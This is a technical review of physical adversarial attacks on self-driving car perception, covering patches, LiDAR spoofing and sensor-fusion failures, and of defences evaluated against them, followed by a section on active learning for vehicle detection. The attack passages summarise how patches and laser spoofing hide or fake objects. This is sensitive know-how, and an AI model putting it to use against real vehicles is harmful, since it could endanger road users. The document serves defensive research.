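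Attacks through LiDAR alone can also defeat fusion. Gupta and Passerone describe the frustum attack, which places false points so that they agree with a real object in the camera image. An image gives a car's direction but not its distance, so false points anywhere along the same line of sight can look consistent with it. The original researchers tested the attack on five models with three kinds of fusion. However, it requires control over where the points appear, which Sato and colleagues achieved only on the VLP-16. The attack may therefore not work on newer sensors.

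### When does another sensor help?

Suppose a car has separate detectors for camera, LiDAR and radar, and an attack has a 10% chance of fooling each one. The next table shows how often the attack succeeds under three late-fusion rules.

| The system reports an object if | Real object hidden, independent failures | False object reported, independent failures | Either attack, all detectors fail together |
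|---|---|---|---|
| Any detector reports it | 0.1% | 27.1% | 10% |
| At least two report it | 2.8% | 2.8% | 10% |
| All three report it | 27.1% | 0.1% | 10% |

Redundancy therefore helps only if the sensors fail independently and the fusion rule lets the correct sensors outvote the wrong one. The object that Cao, Wang and colleagues designed violates the first condition by giving both sensors a common cause of failure. Snow can do the same without an attacker. The models that Cheng and colleagues attacked don't meet the second condition because they don't combine sensor data by voting.

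A car with only a camera and a LiDAR can detect that the two disagree but has no third sensor to help determine which is right. If its fusion rule favours LiDAR, a laser attack is enough to fool it. The review *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) traces how using a laser to remove an obstacle from the LiDAR data can lead to a collision, which requires LiDAR to dominate the fusion and the attack to continue at close range. A second LiDAR may not help. Sato and colleagues point out that several laser devices could attack several sensors, and that manufacturers tend to avoid overlapping LiDAR coverage because the beams interfere.

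Radar is a better candidate for a third sensor because neither printed colours nor laser light affects radio waves. However, it measures direction and shape only coarsely, and attackers can send it false radio signals. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a separate review of 48 studies, cites one in which physical objects interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time, so a third type of sensor doesn't guarantee that the sensors fail independently.

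Khan and colleagues found that most of the 48 studies covered attacks on a single sensor and only a few covered attacks on fusion, with little testing in real conditions. Their own example attack combines an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false LiDAR points. It produced convincing phantom objects, but only in simulation.

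## Which defences hold when the attacker knows about them?

An extra sensor protects a car only in some designs, so researchers have also tried to make the camera detector harder to fool. Their defences usually work against the patterns they were designed for. An adaptive attack is a harder test, because the attacker knows the defence and optimises the pattern to defeat both the defence and the detector.

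Local gradients smoothing (LGS) is a defence that helped a detector in one study but harmed it in another, where the attacker adapted to it. LGS smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, because they tend to differ more in a patch than in an ordinary scene. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested LGS against patches optimised without regard to it, and it raised Faster R-CNN's average precision on people from 46 to 81. When Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, let the attacker adapt, Faster R-CNN scored 24 with LGS and 37 without it. The two studies used different patches, so their scores are not directly comparable. An attacker can beat LGS by searching for smooth patterns, which the stop-sign attack by Eykholt and colleagues already favoured.

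An adaptive attack provides stronger evidence when it breaks a defence than when it fails. If a defence makes it hard to calculate which changes to the pattern would help, the attacker's search may fail even though an effective pattern exists. The attack's success rate is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack the detector while they train it and teach it to find the objects anyway. They look for the model weights that minimise

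average over images of [highest loss over all permitted patterns]

where the loss measures how wrong the detector's boxes are. Developers repeat the attack as the weights change, so each pattern targets the current version of the detector. The finished detector runs at its normal speed and has no separate filter for an attacker to bypass.

PBCAT, from June 2025, combines patches with faint noise. For each training image, the software:

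1. places a square at random inside about half of the labelled boxes, covering 16% of the area if the box is itself square;
2. divides the square into 64 smaller ones and keeps the 32 where changes to the pixels affect the loss most;
3. changes pixels in those 32 squares by up to a quarter of the brightness range, and pixels anywhere in the image by up to 1.6% of it;
4. adjusts the detector to reduce its errors on the altered image.

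Both kinds of change were necessary. To test each trained detector, Li and colleagues optimised AdvPatch, the early person-hiding patch, against it. Training on square patches alone gave an average precision of 35.4, slightly worse than no defence. Adding the noise raised it to 72.8, and choosing the most sensitive small squares raised it to 77.6.

The next table gives average precision for detecting people under white-box attack, with and without PBCAT. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns that cover a whole outfit. The researchers rendered them on a 3D model of a person.

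| Detector and training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS, ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR, ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

PBCAT's training images contained no clothing patterns, so the improvement on outfits shows that the protection extends beyond the attacks used in training. The amount of protection varies a lot between detectors, and on FCOS, PBCAT added only 4 points against the patch. PBCAT lowered Faster R-CNN's accuracy on clean photographs of people only slightly, from 96.2 to 95.4. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 34 for an earlier method that used only noise.

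The method has not been tried on the YOLO family because it starts from an adversarially trained network, and none was available for YOLO. Its best results are all for detecting people. The gain was smaller with optimised patches on all 80 classes of COCO, where average precision rose from 18.4 to 37.8.

Training on too narrow a set of attacks gives much less protection. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small YOLO detector on patched stop signs as a comparison for their own defence. They count an attack as successful if the detector misses the object, gives it the wrong class or places its box badly. The training cut the success rate of one stop-sign attack from 72.8% to 19.0%. Patches on cars still succeeded in 61.4% of frames when their position was fixed (91.3% without any defence) and 50.4% when it varied (86.8% without any defence). The success rate of one type of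 patch on people rose from 58.7% to 64.6%.

### Removing suspicious regions

A second kind of defence finds the patch and blanks it out before the detector processes the image. LGS uses a fixed rule to do this. Others, such as SAC and NAPGuard, use a model trained on examples of patches. NutNet uses a generative model to find areas that don't look like ordinary images.

In the best independent comparison, Zheng and colleagues tested 11 published defences under one protocol, using 94 types of patch made by 13 attack methods on 11 detectors. All the targets were pedestrians. In the main test, the attacker knew the detector but ignored the defence. The table shows average precision over all the detectors, the lowest result for any combination of detector and attack, and the time each defence took.

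| Defence | Average | Lowest | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 71 ms |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | about 30 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 459 ms |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 44 ms |

PAD is far too slow for a moving car. In a physical test with printed patches, it also mistook people for patches and removed them from the image, so several defences that had scored lower in the digital test outperformed it. A car with this fault could fail to detect pedestrians even when no attacker is present.

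The learned defences depend heavily on which patches they were trained on. With SAC, the detectors had an average precision of only 4.2 against a printed pattern called AdvCloak. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their own, more varied patches, which did not include AdvCloak, the average precision rose to 71.3. A similar defence, Ad-YOLO, gained only 4 points from the same retraining. Natural-looking patches, such as pictures of dogs, often escaped removal, but they were also weaker attacks even without a defence. Against one such type, the detectors scored 73.5 both with and without SAC.

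When the attacker adapted, SAC was easy to defeat and PAD was largely unaffected. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's robustness to its large, complex model, which attackers find difficult to optimise against. PAD may become easier to defeat if somebody finds a better search method. Zheng and colleagues also judged Jedi, which removes areas with unusually dense detail, to be fairly robust, reasoning that a patch loses its effect if the attacker removes the detail.

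Results from two other groups suggest that this reasoning doesn't always hold. Li and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on ten defences, including SAC, Jedi and NAPGuard. Jedi did best against AdvPatch, with an average precision of 64.4, but none of the ten scored above 6.0 against either of the two patterned outfits. Jedi scored 2.3 and 0.7 against them, and NAPGuard, one of the strongest defences in the benchmark, scored 2.2 and 0.4. Defences that remove the patch have a problem with these outfits, because blanking out a pattern that covers a person's clothes removes most of the person. Wu and colleagues' smooth patch for stop signs succeeded in 37.5% of frames against the undefended detector and 48.3% against one with Jedi.

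### What a certified defence guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that no pattern within stated limits can succeed, even if the attacker knows about the defence. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) provides such a proof for attacks that hide an object with a single patch.

ObjectSeeker draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts, and the detector runs once with each part blacked out, which makes 120 runs, plus one on the complete image. Suppose a pedestrian has a patch on the chest. One of the horizontal lines passes below the patch, and blacking out everything above that line removes the patch but leaves the legs. If the detector recognises a person from the legs, no pattern on the patch can prevent that, because the patch is blacked out.

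The 121 runs produce many duplicate boxes, which the software has to remove without letting the attacker exploit the removal. It discards a box from a blacked-out image only if a box from the complete image covers more than 60% of it. An attacker might create a false box to get a correct one discarded. But if less than 60% of the correct box lies outside the pedestrian, any box that covers more than 60% of it must also overlap the pedestrian, who therefore remains at least partly boxed.

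Xiang and colleagues certify an object in a test image by making this check for every position the patch could occupy. No single patch of the given size and shape, in any of those positions, can make ObjectSeeker miss a certified object, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. The table gives the percentage of objects certified in two collections of everyday photographs, VOC and COCO. The patch is a square covering 1% of the image. The detector is YOLOR, set to find 80% of the VOC objects and 60% of the COCO objects when there is no attack.

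| Position of the patch | Pascal VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 41.5% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 28.8% |
| On the object | 18.0% | 15.5% |

The low figures for patches on objects partly reflect the size of the patch. In a driving image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a square patch covering 1% of the area is 144 pixels wide. It would hide most of a pedestrian 150 pixels tall, and nobody could be expected to detect a pedestrian so well hidden. An A4 sheet on the same pedestrian would measure only about 18 by 25 pixels, so a larger share of pedestrians could probably be certified against it.

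The guarantee is weak. By default, it requires only a box of the right class that overlaps some part of the object, so a box around the whole image would satisfy it. It doesn't cover appearing attacks. Defending against two patches requires many more combinations of blacked-out areas, and a small trial with two half-sized patches certified only 5.1% of objects when the patches could be placed on them. Certification also requires the object's true box, which is unknown on the road, so a car can't tell whether the guarantee covers the pedestrian ahead.

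ObjectSeeker lowers accuracy on clean images by only about one point, but Wu and colleagues measured its processing time at 96.6 times the normal. Xiang and colleagues report reducing this to 40 milliseconds per image with eight graphics processors and other optimisations, which is a lot of hardware for one camera.

ObjectSeeker also did worse than uncertified defences in ordinary attack tests. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, YOLOv3 scored 69.2 with ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with NutNet against a single T-SEA patch. In the car tests by Wu and colleagues, ObjectSeeker made almost no difference, with attacks succeeding in 91.3% and 87.3% of frames. The scoring may explain part of this, because Wu and colleagues count a badly placed box as a success for the attacker, while ObjectSeeker's guarantee allows such boxes.

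### How AdROD randomises the detector

AdROD, from August 2026, changes the detector before an attacker can optimise a pattern against it. For each camera frame, the software draws random numbers and uses them to generate ten slightly different detectors. A hypernetwork, which is a neural network that produces weights for another network, turns the random numbers into small changes to an existing detector. For each layer it modifies, the new weights are

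new weights = original weights + *B* × *A*

where *B* is a tall, narrow table of numbers and *A* a short, wide one. If a layer has a 256 by 256 table of weights, changing each weight separately takes 65,536 numbers. AdROD uses a width of four, so *B* and *A* together contain only 2,048. This reduces the hypernetwork for a small YOLO model from 635 million parameters to about 10 million.

The same random numbers also determine how the software shuffles the image. It cuts the image into blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and rearranges the 16 pixels in each block, using a different order for each colour. Each generated detector receives the image shuffled in its own order and has learned to detect objects in images shuffled that way. The shuffling preserves the outlines of cars and signs but destroys the fine detail of the patch.

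Neither varied weights nor shuffled images are enough alone. An attack on stop signs succeeded in 72.8% of frames against the original detector, 61.3% with varied weights, 49.8% with shuffled images and 19.5% with both. The defended versions accepted every object that any of the ten detectors reported, which also let in many false alarms. Mean average precision on clean images fell from 56.2 to 42.4.

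AdROD therefore uses disagreement between the detectors as a sign of attack. Suppose five detectors give a patched stop sign scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.80, because the patch fools only three of them. The average is 0.35, the same as for a harmless shadow that all five score at 0.35, but only the sign's scores vary. AdROD measures this variation at each position in the image. It keeps any detection with a confidence of at least 0.5, and keeps a less confident one only if it is at one of the ten positions where the scores vary most. It then merges these detections with the original detector's results. This restored the clean score to 54.1 with almost no loss of protection.

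The procedure can run continuously or on demand. In on-demand mode, only the original detector and a tracker run at first. If a tracked object vanishes suddenly and stays missing for three frames, the software generates new detectors one at a time until one finds the object.

### Results on cars and stop signs

The table compares AdROD in continuous mode with other defences in the tests by Wu and colleagues. The first three columns of numbers give the percentage of frames in which the attack succeeded.

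| Defence | Car, fixed patch | Car, varied patch | Stop sign | Clean mAP | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 86.8 | 72.8 | 56.2 | 1.0× |
| LGS | 64.8 | 66.7 | 52.1 | 47.2 | 1.1× |
| SAC | 64.4 | 53.4 | 72.8 | 55.8 | 5.6× |
| Adversarial training on stop signs | 61.4 | 50.4 | 19.0 | 53.9 | 1.0× |
| AdROD | 24.7 | 28.8 | 19.5 | 54.1 | 13.1× |

AdROD clearly did best on cars, although it was trained only on ordinary images. On stop signs, it matched the detector trained for that exact attack. The car result comes from 218 frames with digitally added patches, and roughly a quarter of the attacks still worked.

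The physical tests all used stop signs. One test used a printed patch and a car approaching from 20 metres on a private road. Attacks succeeded in 2.5% of frames with the defence in continuous mode and 5.8% in on-demand mode. Without a defence, the patch succeeded in every frame between 8 and 4 metres.

The results were weaker in a vehicle security challenge, where a third party recorded a car approaching the sign at 20 km/h and gave Wu and colleagues the data afterwards. They had prepared two patches. One patch's success rate fell from 75.9% to 31.0% in continuous mode and 34.5% on demand, and the other's fell from 71.9% to 21.9% and 34.4%. These percentages match counts out of 29 and 32 frames, so at ten frames a second each recording may have lasted only about three seconds. The camera's wide view made the sign look smaller, which could explain the difference from the private road.

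In simulation, the researchers tested whether the car would stop for the sign. It began braking once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short period, at least two of them consecutive. Without a defence, it missed more stops at higher speeds. With AdROD, it missed none at 20 to 35 km/h in either mode. At 40 km/h, it still missed none in continuous mode but occasionally missed one in on-demand mode. The sign appears in fewer frames at that speed, and the software needs some frames to start a track and three more to detect that the sign has disappeared. The researchers did not run an equivalent test with a patched car or pedestrian in the road.

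### Attacks adapted to AdROD

Wu and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole design, including the hypernetwork, but can't predict the random numbers. The attacker generates some detectors of the same kind and optimises a patch to fool all of them and the original. The most successful patch worked in 25.7% of frames, compared with 19.5% for one made without knowledge of AdROD. The attacker then also tried to make the generated detectors' outputs agree, so that AdROD would not detect the attack. This did no better, apparently because a pattern that serves both aims hides the sign less well.

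The increase from 19.5% to 25.7% is small, but 25.7% may not be the limit. The best patch came from a search that used two generated detectors at a time. Using ten should have given the attacker a better sample of the defence, but with the same knowledge it produced a patch that worked in only 15.3% of frames. That patch also had a success rate of only 22.2% against the original detector, compared with 62.1% for the patch made with two. Perhaps no single pattern can fool so many detectors at once, or the search may have been too short or too simple to find one. A longer search by another group would help to settle this, and it should include cars, because the adaptive tests covered only stop signs.

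So far, only AdROD's developers have evaluated it. Even in the security challenge, outsiders only made the recording. PBCAT has also been evaluated only by its developers, and the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues includes neither defence. The evidence against removal methods is stronger because three groups found serious weaknesses in them, although two of those groups were promoting a rival defence.

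### Lost accuracy and delay

A defence would make a car miss some extra objects on every journey, while attacks are presumably rare. Figures from Wu and colleagues give a rough estimate of how common patches must be for the protection to outweigh those misses. On clean images, AdROD in continuous mode found 50.8% of objects and the undefended detector 51.5%, a loss of 0.7 percentage points. On cars with a fixed patch, it cut the attack's success by 66.6 points. The loss and the gain balance when about 1% of objects carry a patch (0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 66.6)). LGS loses 7.9 points on clean images and gains 26.5 under attack, so it breaks even when about 23% of objects carry a patch.

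Real roads have far fewer patches than that, so an undefended detector would miss fewer objects overall. Counting misses understates the danger of patches, because ordinary misses often involve small or distant objects and last a frame or two, whereas a patch can hide a nearby object for as long as the car needs to detect it. Even so, a defence that noticeably reduces accuracy in ordinary driving is hard to justify.

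Delay is the larger problem for AdROD. On a small computer of the kind used in vehicles, continuous mode processed 5.4 frames a second, and a car at 40 km/h travels about 2 metres between frames. On-demand mode processed 68.7 frames a second without an attack. Under attack it averaged 13.9, which is fast enough to meet the 100-millisecond deadline for perception that Wu and colleagues take from earlier research. They calculate that on-demand mode takes about five times as long per frame under attack, which corresponds to generating three or four detectors. A frame that needs all ten detectors takes about 185 milliseconds, as in continuous mode, and misses the deadline.

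The main simulation ran at 20 frames a second, faster than either mode reached on that computer during an attack. Wu and colleagues repeated it at lower rates. At 20 to 30 km/h, the car almost never missed a stop in either mode, even at 5 frames a second. At 40 km/h, continuous mode again missed none, but on-demand mode missed more stops at 5 to 10 frames a second.

On-demand mode is the more practical of the two, since it adds only 3% to the processing time in ordinary driving and leaves the original detector's results unchanged until an object disappears. But it can't recover an object that the patch hides from the moment it comes into view, because the tracker never started following it. Tracker hijacking, which shifts a vehicle's box sideways, might not trigger it either, since the tracker still has a box to follow. Wu and colleagues suggest running the full group of detectors at regular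 intervals to catch objects hidden from the start.

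## What is active learning, and how did it improve on-road vehicle recognition?

Most of these defences change the detector or the image it receives, but developers can also change the examples the detector learns from. They can record far more video than people can label, and much of it repeats what the detector already handles well. In active learning, an algorithm or an operator selects the most informative examples, and people label only those.

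### The training loop

The developer starts with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled images, then works in rounds:

1. Train a detector on the labelled set.
2. Use a query function, the rule that decides which examples to label next, to choose a batch from the pool.
3. Have people label the batch.
4. Move the batch from the pool to the labelled set, retrain the detector, and repeat until the labelling budget runs out.

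*Portable Active Learning for Object Detection* (2026) writes the update after round *r* as

*L*ᵣ₊₁ = *L*ᵣ ∪ *S*ᵣ and *U*ᵣ₊₁ = *U*ᵣ − *S*ᵣ

where *L* is the labelled set, *U* the pool and *S* the chosen batch. Every batch has the same number of images. The aim is to reach the highest accuracy on a separate set of test images with the least labelling.

The number of images only roughly measures the labelling work, because people have to draw a box around every object. Labelling 100 images takes 400 boxes if each shows four cars on a quiet road, but 2,000 if each shows 20 road users at a junction. *Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection* (2026) therefore fixes the number of images in each round and also caps the total number of objects that people label over all rounds.

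### Why some examples are worth more than others

A detector might give each image region a single score from 0 to 100 and call it a vehicle if the score is above some threshold. If its training data contain a non-vehicle at 30 and a vehicle at 70, any threshold between the two would fit. Labelling a vehicle that scores 90 would not narrow this range, but labelling a region that scores 50 would halve it.

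If the developer starts with no labels and always queries the score in the middle of the range where the right threshold could still be, ten labels narrow that range to about 0.1% of its original width. Ten labels at random scores leave about 17% on average, assuming the right threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the original range.

Sivaraman calls the part that the labels leave open the region of uncertainty. For a training set *S*, it is

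*R*(*S*) = all examples *x* for which some classifier *v* fits every example in *S* but gets *x* wrong

Labelling an example outside this region leaves the classifier unchanged. Labelling one inside it shrinks the region.

Images vary in far more ways than a single score, so nobody can work out the region exactly. Developers instead look for signs that an example lies inside it, such as a score close to the detector's decision threshold or a mistake by the detector. If a detector fits all its training examples but gets a new one wrong, the new example must be inside the region, because the detector is itself a classifier of the kind the definition describes.

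### The first detector

Sivaraman and Trivedi applied active learning to vehicle detection in a 2010 paper. Sivaraman's thesis, which gives a full account, describes the work as the first use of active learning to build a complete system for recognising and tracking vehicles on the road.

Their detector, which was not a neural network, examined rectangular windows of many sizes across the camera image. In each window, it compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, which reveals edges, bars and symmetrical shapes like those on the back of a car. A single comparison is unreliable, so a learning method called AdaBoost combined many in a weighted vote. The votes formed a cascade of stages, and a window had to pass every stage to count as a vehicle. The early stages rejected most of the background with very little computation.

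Such a detector has to reject background extremely reliably. In a later study, Sivaraman and Trivedi used 15 stages with a target error of one half for each, so about one background window in 33,000 should pass them all (0.5¹⁵). *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) gives a ratio of up to 100,000 background examples per object for detectors of this type. At that ratio, the cascade would still produce about three false alarms per vehicle.

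For the first round, Sivaraman and Trivedi trained a 30-stage cascade in the conventional way. They used 7,500 images of vehicles from many hours of driving on San Diego highways, and 20,500 random images of other things. This detector found most vehicles but produced several false alarms per frame.

### Marking mistakes in QUAIL

They then built an interface called QUAIL, short for "query and archiving interface for active learning". It ran the first detector on random frames of new video and outlined each detection in green. An operator marked the false alarms in blue and any missed vehicles in red. QUAIL saved the missed and correctly detected vehicles as positive examples and the false alarms as negative ones.

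The operator was therefore part of the query function. The correct detections were less informative than the mistakes, since many correct detections probably lay outside the region of uncertainty. Sivaraman and Trivedi kept them so that the new training set would not contain too many examples of one kind.

For the second round, they trained a new cascade of 20 stages on 10,000 images of vehicles and 12,172 images of other things, all of them false alarms from the first detector. False alarms, such as a shadow detected as a car, are more useful for training than random pieces of sky or road because they show where the detector goes wrong. Random pieces add little once it can reject them.

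### The particle filter

The complete system, ALVeRT, added a particle filter to track vehicles. The filter keeps many guesses, or particles, about where each vehicle is. For each new frame, it draws guesses from those that best fitted the previous frame, moves them according to a model of motion, and gives more weight to those that agree with the new detections.

Some of the guesses in each frame come directly from the new detections, so the tracker can pick up vehicles that have just appeared. The tracker also gives all the vehicles equal weight so that the guesses don't all collect on one well-detected car.

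When the detector misses a car for a frame, the tracker uses the earlier guesses to keep following it. In one urban frame, for example, dirt on the windscreen hid the car ahead from the detector, but the tracker was still following the car in the next frame.

### Results on three roads

Sivaraman and Trivedi tested both detectors and the complete system on three video clips recorded from the same test car in 2009. The first clip has 1,600 consecutive frames and the other two have 300 each.

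| Clip and system | Recall | False share of detections | False alarms per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highway, sunny, rush hour** | | | |
| First detector | 89.5% | 51.1% | 4.2 |
| Retrained detector | 93.5% | 7.1% | 0.32 |
| Retrained detector and tracker | 95.0% | 6.4% | 0.29 |
| **Urban road, cloudy, dirty windscreen** | | | |
| First detector | 83.5% | 79.7% | 4.0 |
| Retrained detector | 80.2% | 41.7% | 0.72 |
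| Retrained detector and tracker | 91.7% | 25.5% | 0.39 |
| **Highway, sunny, midday** | | | |
| First detector | 98.1% | 45.8% | 2.7 |
| Retrained detector | 98.8% | 10.3% | 0.37 |
| Retrained detector and tracker | 99.8% | 8.5% | 0.28 |

On the first clip, the retrained detector made 4.2 correct detections and 0.32 false ones per frame, which is consistent with its false detection rate of 7.1% (0.32 ÷ (4.2 + 0.32)).

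A stricter threshold can also reduce false alarms, but it can't find more vehicles. On both highways, recall rose while false alarms fell, so the retrained detector was better at telling vehicles from background. The result on the urban clip is less clear because recall fell by 3.3 points. That clip has only about 1.2 vehicles per frame, or some 370 sightings, so the fall amounts to about 12 sightings, which could be one car missed for 12 frames. False alarms over the clip fell from about 1,200 to about 216, a change much too large to dismiss in the same way.

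Sivaraman summarises the result as a reduction in false positives "by an order of magnitude". Retraining alone achieved that only on the first clip, where false positives fell by a factor of 13, compared with 5.6 on the urban road and 7.3 on the second highway. Retraining and tracking together reduced them roughly tenfold or more on all three clips.

It's also unclear how much the tracker would have helped the first detector, because the published results don't include the two together. Sivaraman and Trivedi argued that several false alarms per frame would create false tracks, and that only the retrained detector was therefore good enough to build on. This seems likely if the false alarms persist in the same place, but the tracker might remove many of them if they jump around from frame to frame.

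### Was it the selection that helped?

The second detector was trained on 22,172 images and the first on 28,000, so a larger training set can't explain the improvement. But the second set had more vehicles, new footage, and a different balance of positive and negative examples. The second detector also used a cascade with fewer stages, and the operator had spent extra time labelling.

The 2010 results show that a second round of labelling helped a lot, but not how much of the gain came from choosing the examples. To measure that, Sivaraman and Trivedi would have needed a third detector, trained on the same number of examples drawn at random from the new footage.

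Other work on object detection also suggests that choosing the false alarms mattered. Sung and Poggio used the same idea for face detection in the mid-1990s, according to Shrivastava and colleagues. Developers train a detector on objects and random background, run it on a larger set of images, add its false alarms to the training data and train it again, usually only once. This technique, now called hard negative mining, became standard in object detection, and Dalal and Triggs used it in their well-known pedestrian detector.

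The negative half of the 2010 method is very close to ordinary hard negative mining, in which the images already have labels, so software can tell which detections are false. QUAIL used unlabelled video, so a person had to decide, and it also collected vehicles that the detector had missed. The method's main novelty was therefore using both kinds of mistake from new road video, followed by tracking. Sivaraman also cites a 2005 pedestrian detector by Abramson and Freund that used a similar visual interface to cut false alarms.

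The tests were also small and local. All three clips came from the San Diego area and from the same test car that had supplied the first round of training images. They contain 2,200 frames in total, but far fewer distinct situations, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The retrained detector also did better than the other one on 126 still photographs from Caltech. This is some evidence that the improvement extends beyond one car and its camera, but the photographs show only the backs of vehicles. The results are little evidence of how the detector would perform in snow, at night or in a city with different vehicles.

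### Three ways to choose examples

In a 2011 comparative study, Sivaraman and Trivedi trained an initial detector on 10,000 labelled vehicles and 15,000 labelled negatives, then used it to choose examples in three ways.

- **Query by misclassification** was the QUAIL method. The operator marked false alarms and missed vehicles in new video.
- **Query by confidence on new video** chose regions that the detector was unsure about, and a person labelled them.
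- **Query by confidence on labelled images** applied the same rule to the images that people had already labelled, so it needed no further labelling.

The new video consisted of nine scenes of dense traffic, each about two minutes long. For comparison, the researchers trained detectors on examples chosen at random from the original labelled set.

For the AdaBoost detector, they converted the weighted vote *H* into a probability that the region is a vehicle:

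*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−2*H*))

The rule selects a region if *p* is within a small distance of 0.5, say 0.1. The software would then select a region with a vote of 0.1, which has a probability of 0.55, but not one with a vote of 1, which has a probability of 0.88. If that second region is actually a shadow, the detector has made a confident mistake, which the rule will not select but an operator watching the video will catch. This may be why query by misclassification did better in most of the tests.

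The first experiment used a different type of detector. It counts the directions of edges in small cells of the image, then separates vehicles from background with a support vector machine, a method that finds a boundary between two classes. The researchers trained each version on only 1,000 examples and tested it on the Caltech photographs.

| How the examples were chosen | Recall | Precision | Time to label 1,000 queried examples |
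|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 44.4% | 59.0% | – |
| Query by confidence | 54.8% | 60% | 3.0 hours |
| Query by misclassification | 77.8% | 81.4% | 2.3 hours |

The recall figures correspond to 56, 69 and 98 detected vehicles out of 126. Query by misclassification leads by too much for a few favorable photographs to explain, but each method has only one reported result.

The second experiment used the AdaBoost cascade again, with training sets of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 examples. The test clip had 1,600 frames and 7,017 vehicles, and was apparently the same rush-hour recording used in 2010. With 2,500 examples, query by confidence on the labelled images produced the best detector, and random selection beat both methods that used new video. With 5,000 examples, all three active methods beat random selection and performed similarly, with query by misclassification slightly ahead. Query by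 misclassification was also the best overall choice for accuracy.

The small training set was therefore a problem only for the two methods that used new video. Sivaraman argues that 2,500 examples from new video are too few to represent the variety of vehicles and backgrounds in training images of such low resolution (24 by 18 pixels). But in the first experiment, examples from new video helped a lot with a training set of only 1,000, so the minimum useful number must depend on the detector, the image resolution or the test.

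### New footage or better selection?

The comparison between random selection and query by misclassification has the same weakness as the 2010 study. The random examples came from the old footage and the queried ones from the new, so any advantage could come from the footage rather than the selection method.

Query by confidence on labelled images avoids this problem because it used the original images, as random selection did. It still produced a better detector at 2,500 and 5,000 examples, which is the clearest evidence in either study that selection itself helps. The comparison is imperfect because the method could take several overlapping regions around one labelled vehicle, and the detector that chose them had learned from the full set of 25,000 examples. Query by confidence also gave similar results on old and new images once the training set was large enough, which suggests that new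 footage was not the main source of the gain.

These findings make it more likely that selection also contributed to the 2010 result. They don't show how much it contributed, because the 2010 method selected examples based on mistakes rather than confidence scores.

### What the labels cost

Sivaraman and Trivedi also timed the labelling, which few earlier studies had done. The next table gives the total human time for each version of the AdaBoost detector, including time spent on the original labelled set. The first two figures for random selection are projections.

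| How the examples were chosen | 2,500 examples | 5,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.0 hours | 14.0 hours | 27.8 hours |
| Confidence, labelled images | 27.8 hours | 27.8 hours | 27.8 hours |
| Misclassification, new video | 30.3 hours | 31.8 hours | 34.8 hours |
| Confidence, new video | 30.6 hours | 32.4 hours | 35.4 hours |

None of the active methods reduced the total time. All three needed an initial detector, and labelling the data for it took 27.8 hours, which was most of the work for each method. The study did not test a smaller initial set, so its results don't show how much of that time was necessary.

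The additional labels were faster to make, however. Labeling took about 10 seconds per vehicle for the original set, but query by misclassification took 7 hours for 10,000 examples, or 2.5 seconds each. The difference was similar in Abramson and Freund's pedestrian project, where deciding whether a ready-made box held a pedestrian took about 3 seconds and drawing a new box took about 20. Much of the time saved therefore comes from letting the detector draw the boxes, whichever examples the developer chooses, though a person must still draw boxes around the vehicles it misses.

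Selecting examples can make each one slower to label. Query by confidence picks ambiguous regions, which people find harder to judge, so labeling 10,000 examples took 7.6 hours, slightly longer than with query by misclassification.

At 10 seconds per vehicle, the 7 hours spent on query by misclassification would have been enough to label about 2,500 more vehicles conventionally. A comparison at equal labelling time would therefore compare the 10,000 queried examples with about 12,500 random ones. The study instead compared equal numbers of examples, which favours the active methods if their extra labour is ignored.

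Finding mistakes also requires somebody to watch the video, including the many frames the detector got right. *Temporal Coherence for Active Learning in Videos* (2019) automates this search. The software follows each detection forwards and backwards through a road video and links detections that seem to belong to the same object into a track. A detection with no counterpart in the neighbouring frames is probably a false alarm, and a gap in a track probably means that the detector missed the object there. Before anyone labels a frame, the software estimates how many errors of both kinds it contains, and people then label the frames with the highest estimates. An object that the detector misses in every frame leaves no track, so this method cannot find it, although an operator using QUAIL could.

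## Does active learning still beat random selection with current detectors?

Sivaraman and Trivedi's detector gave each window of an image a single score, and a score near zero marked an example worth labelling. A neural detector returns many boxes per image, each with class scores, and its inner layers also produce a numerical description of each box's appearance. Query functions, which choose the examples to label, use these outputs in several ways. They are usually tested by comparing the resulting detector with a random baseline, a detector trained on the same number of labels chosen at random.

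### How a query function scores an example

Entropy measures how unsure the detector is about a class. If it gives a probability *p* that a box holds a cyclist, the entropy is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is highest, at 1, when *p* is 0.5, and falls to 0.29 when *p* is 0.95. Ranking boxes by entropy is therefore much like query by confidence, and it misses the same high-confidence mistakes.

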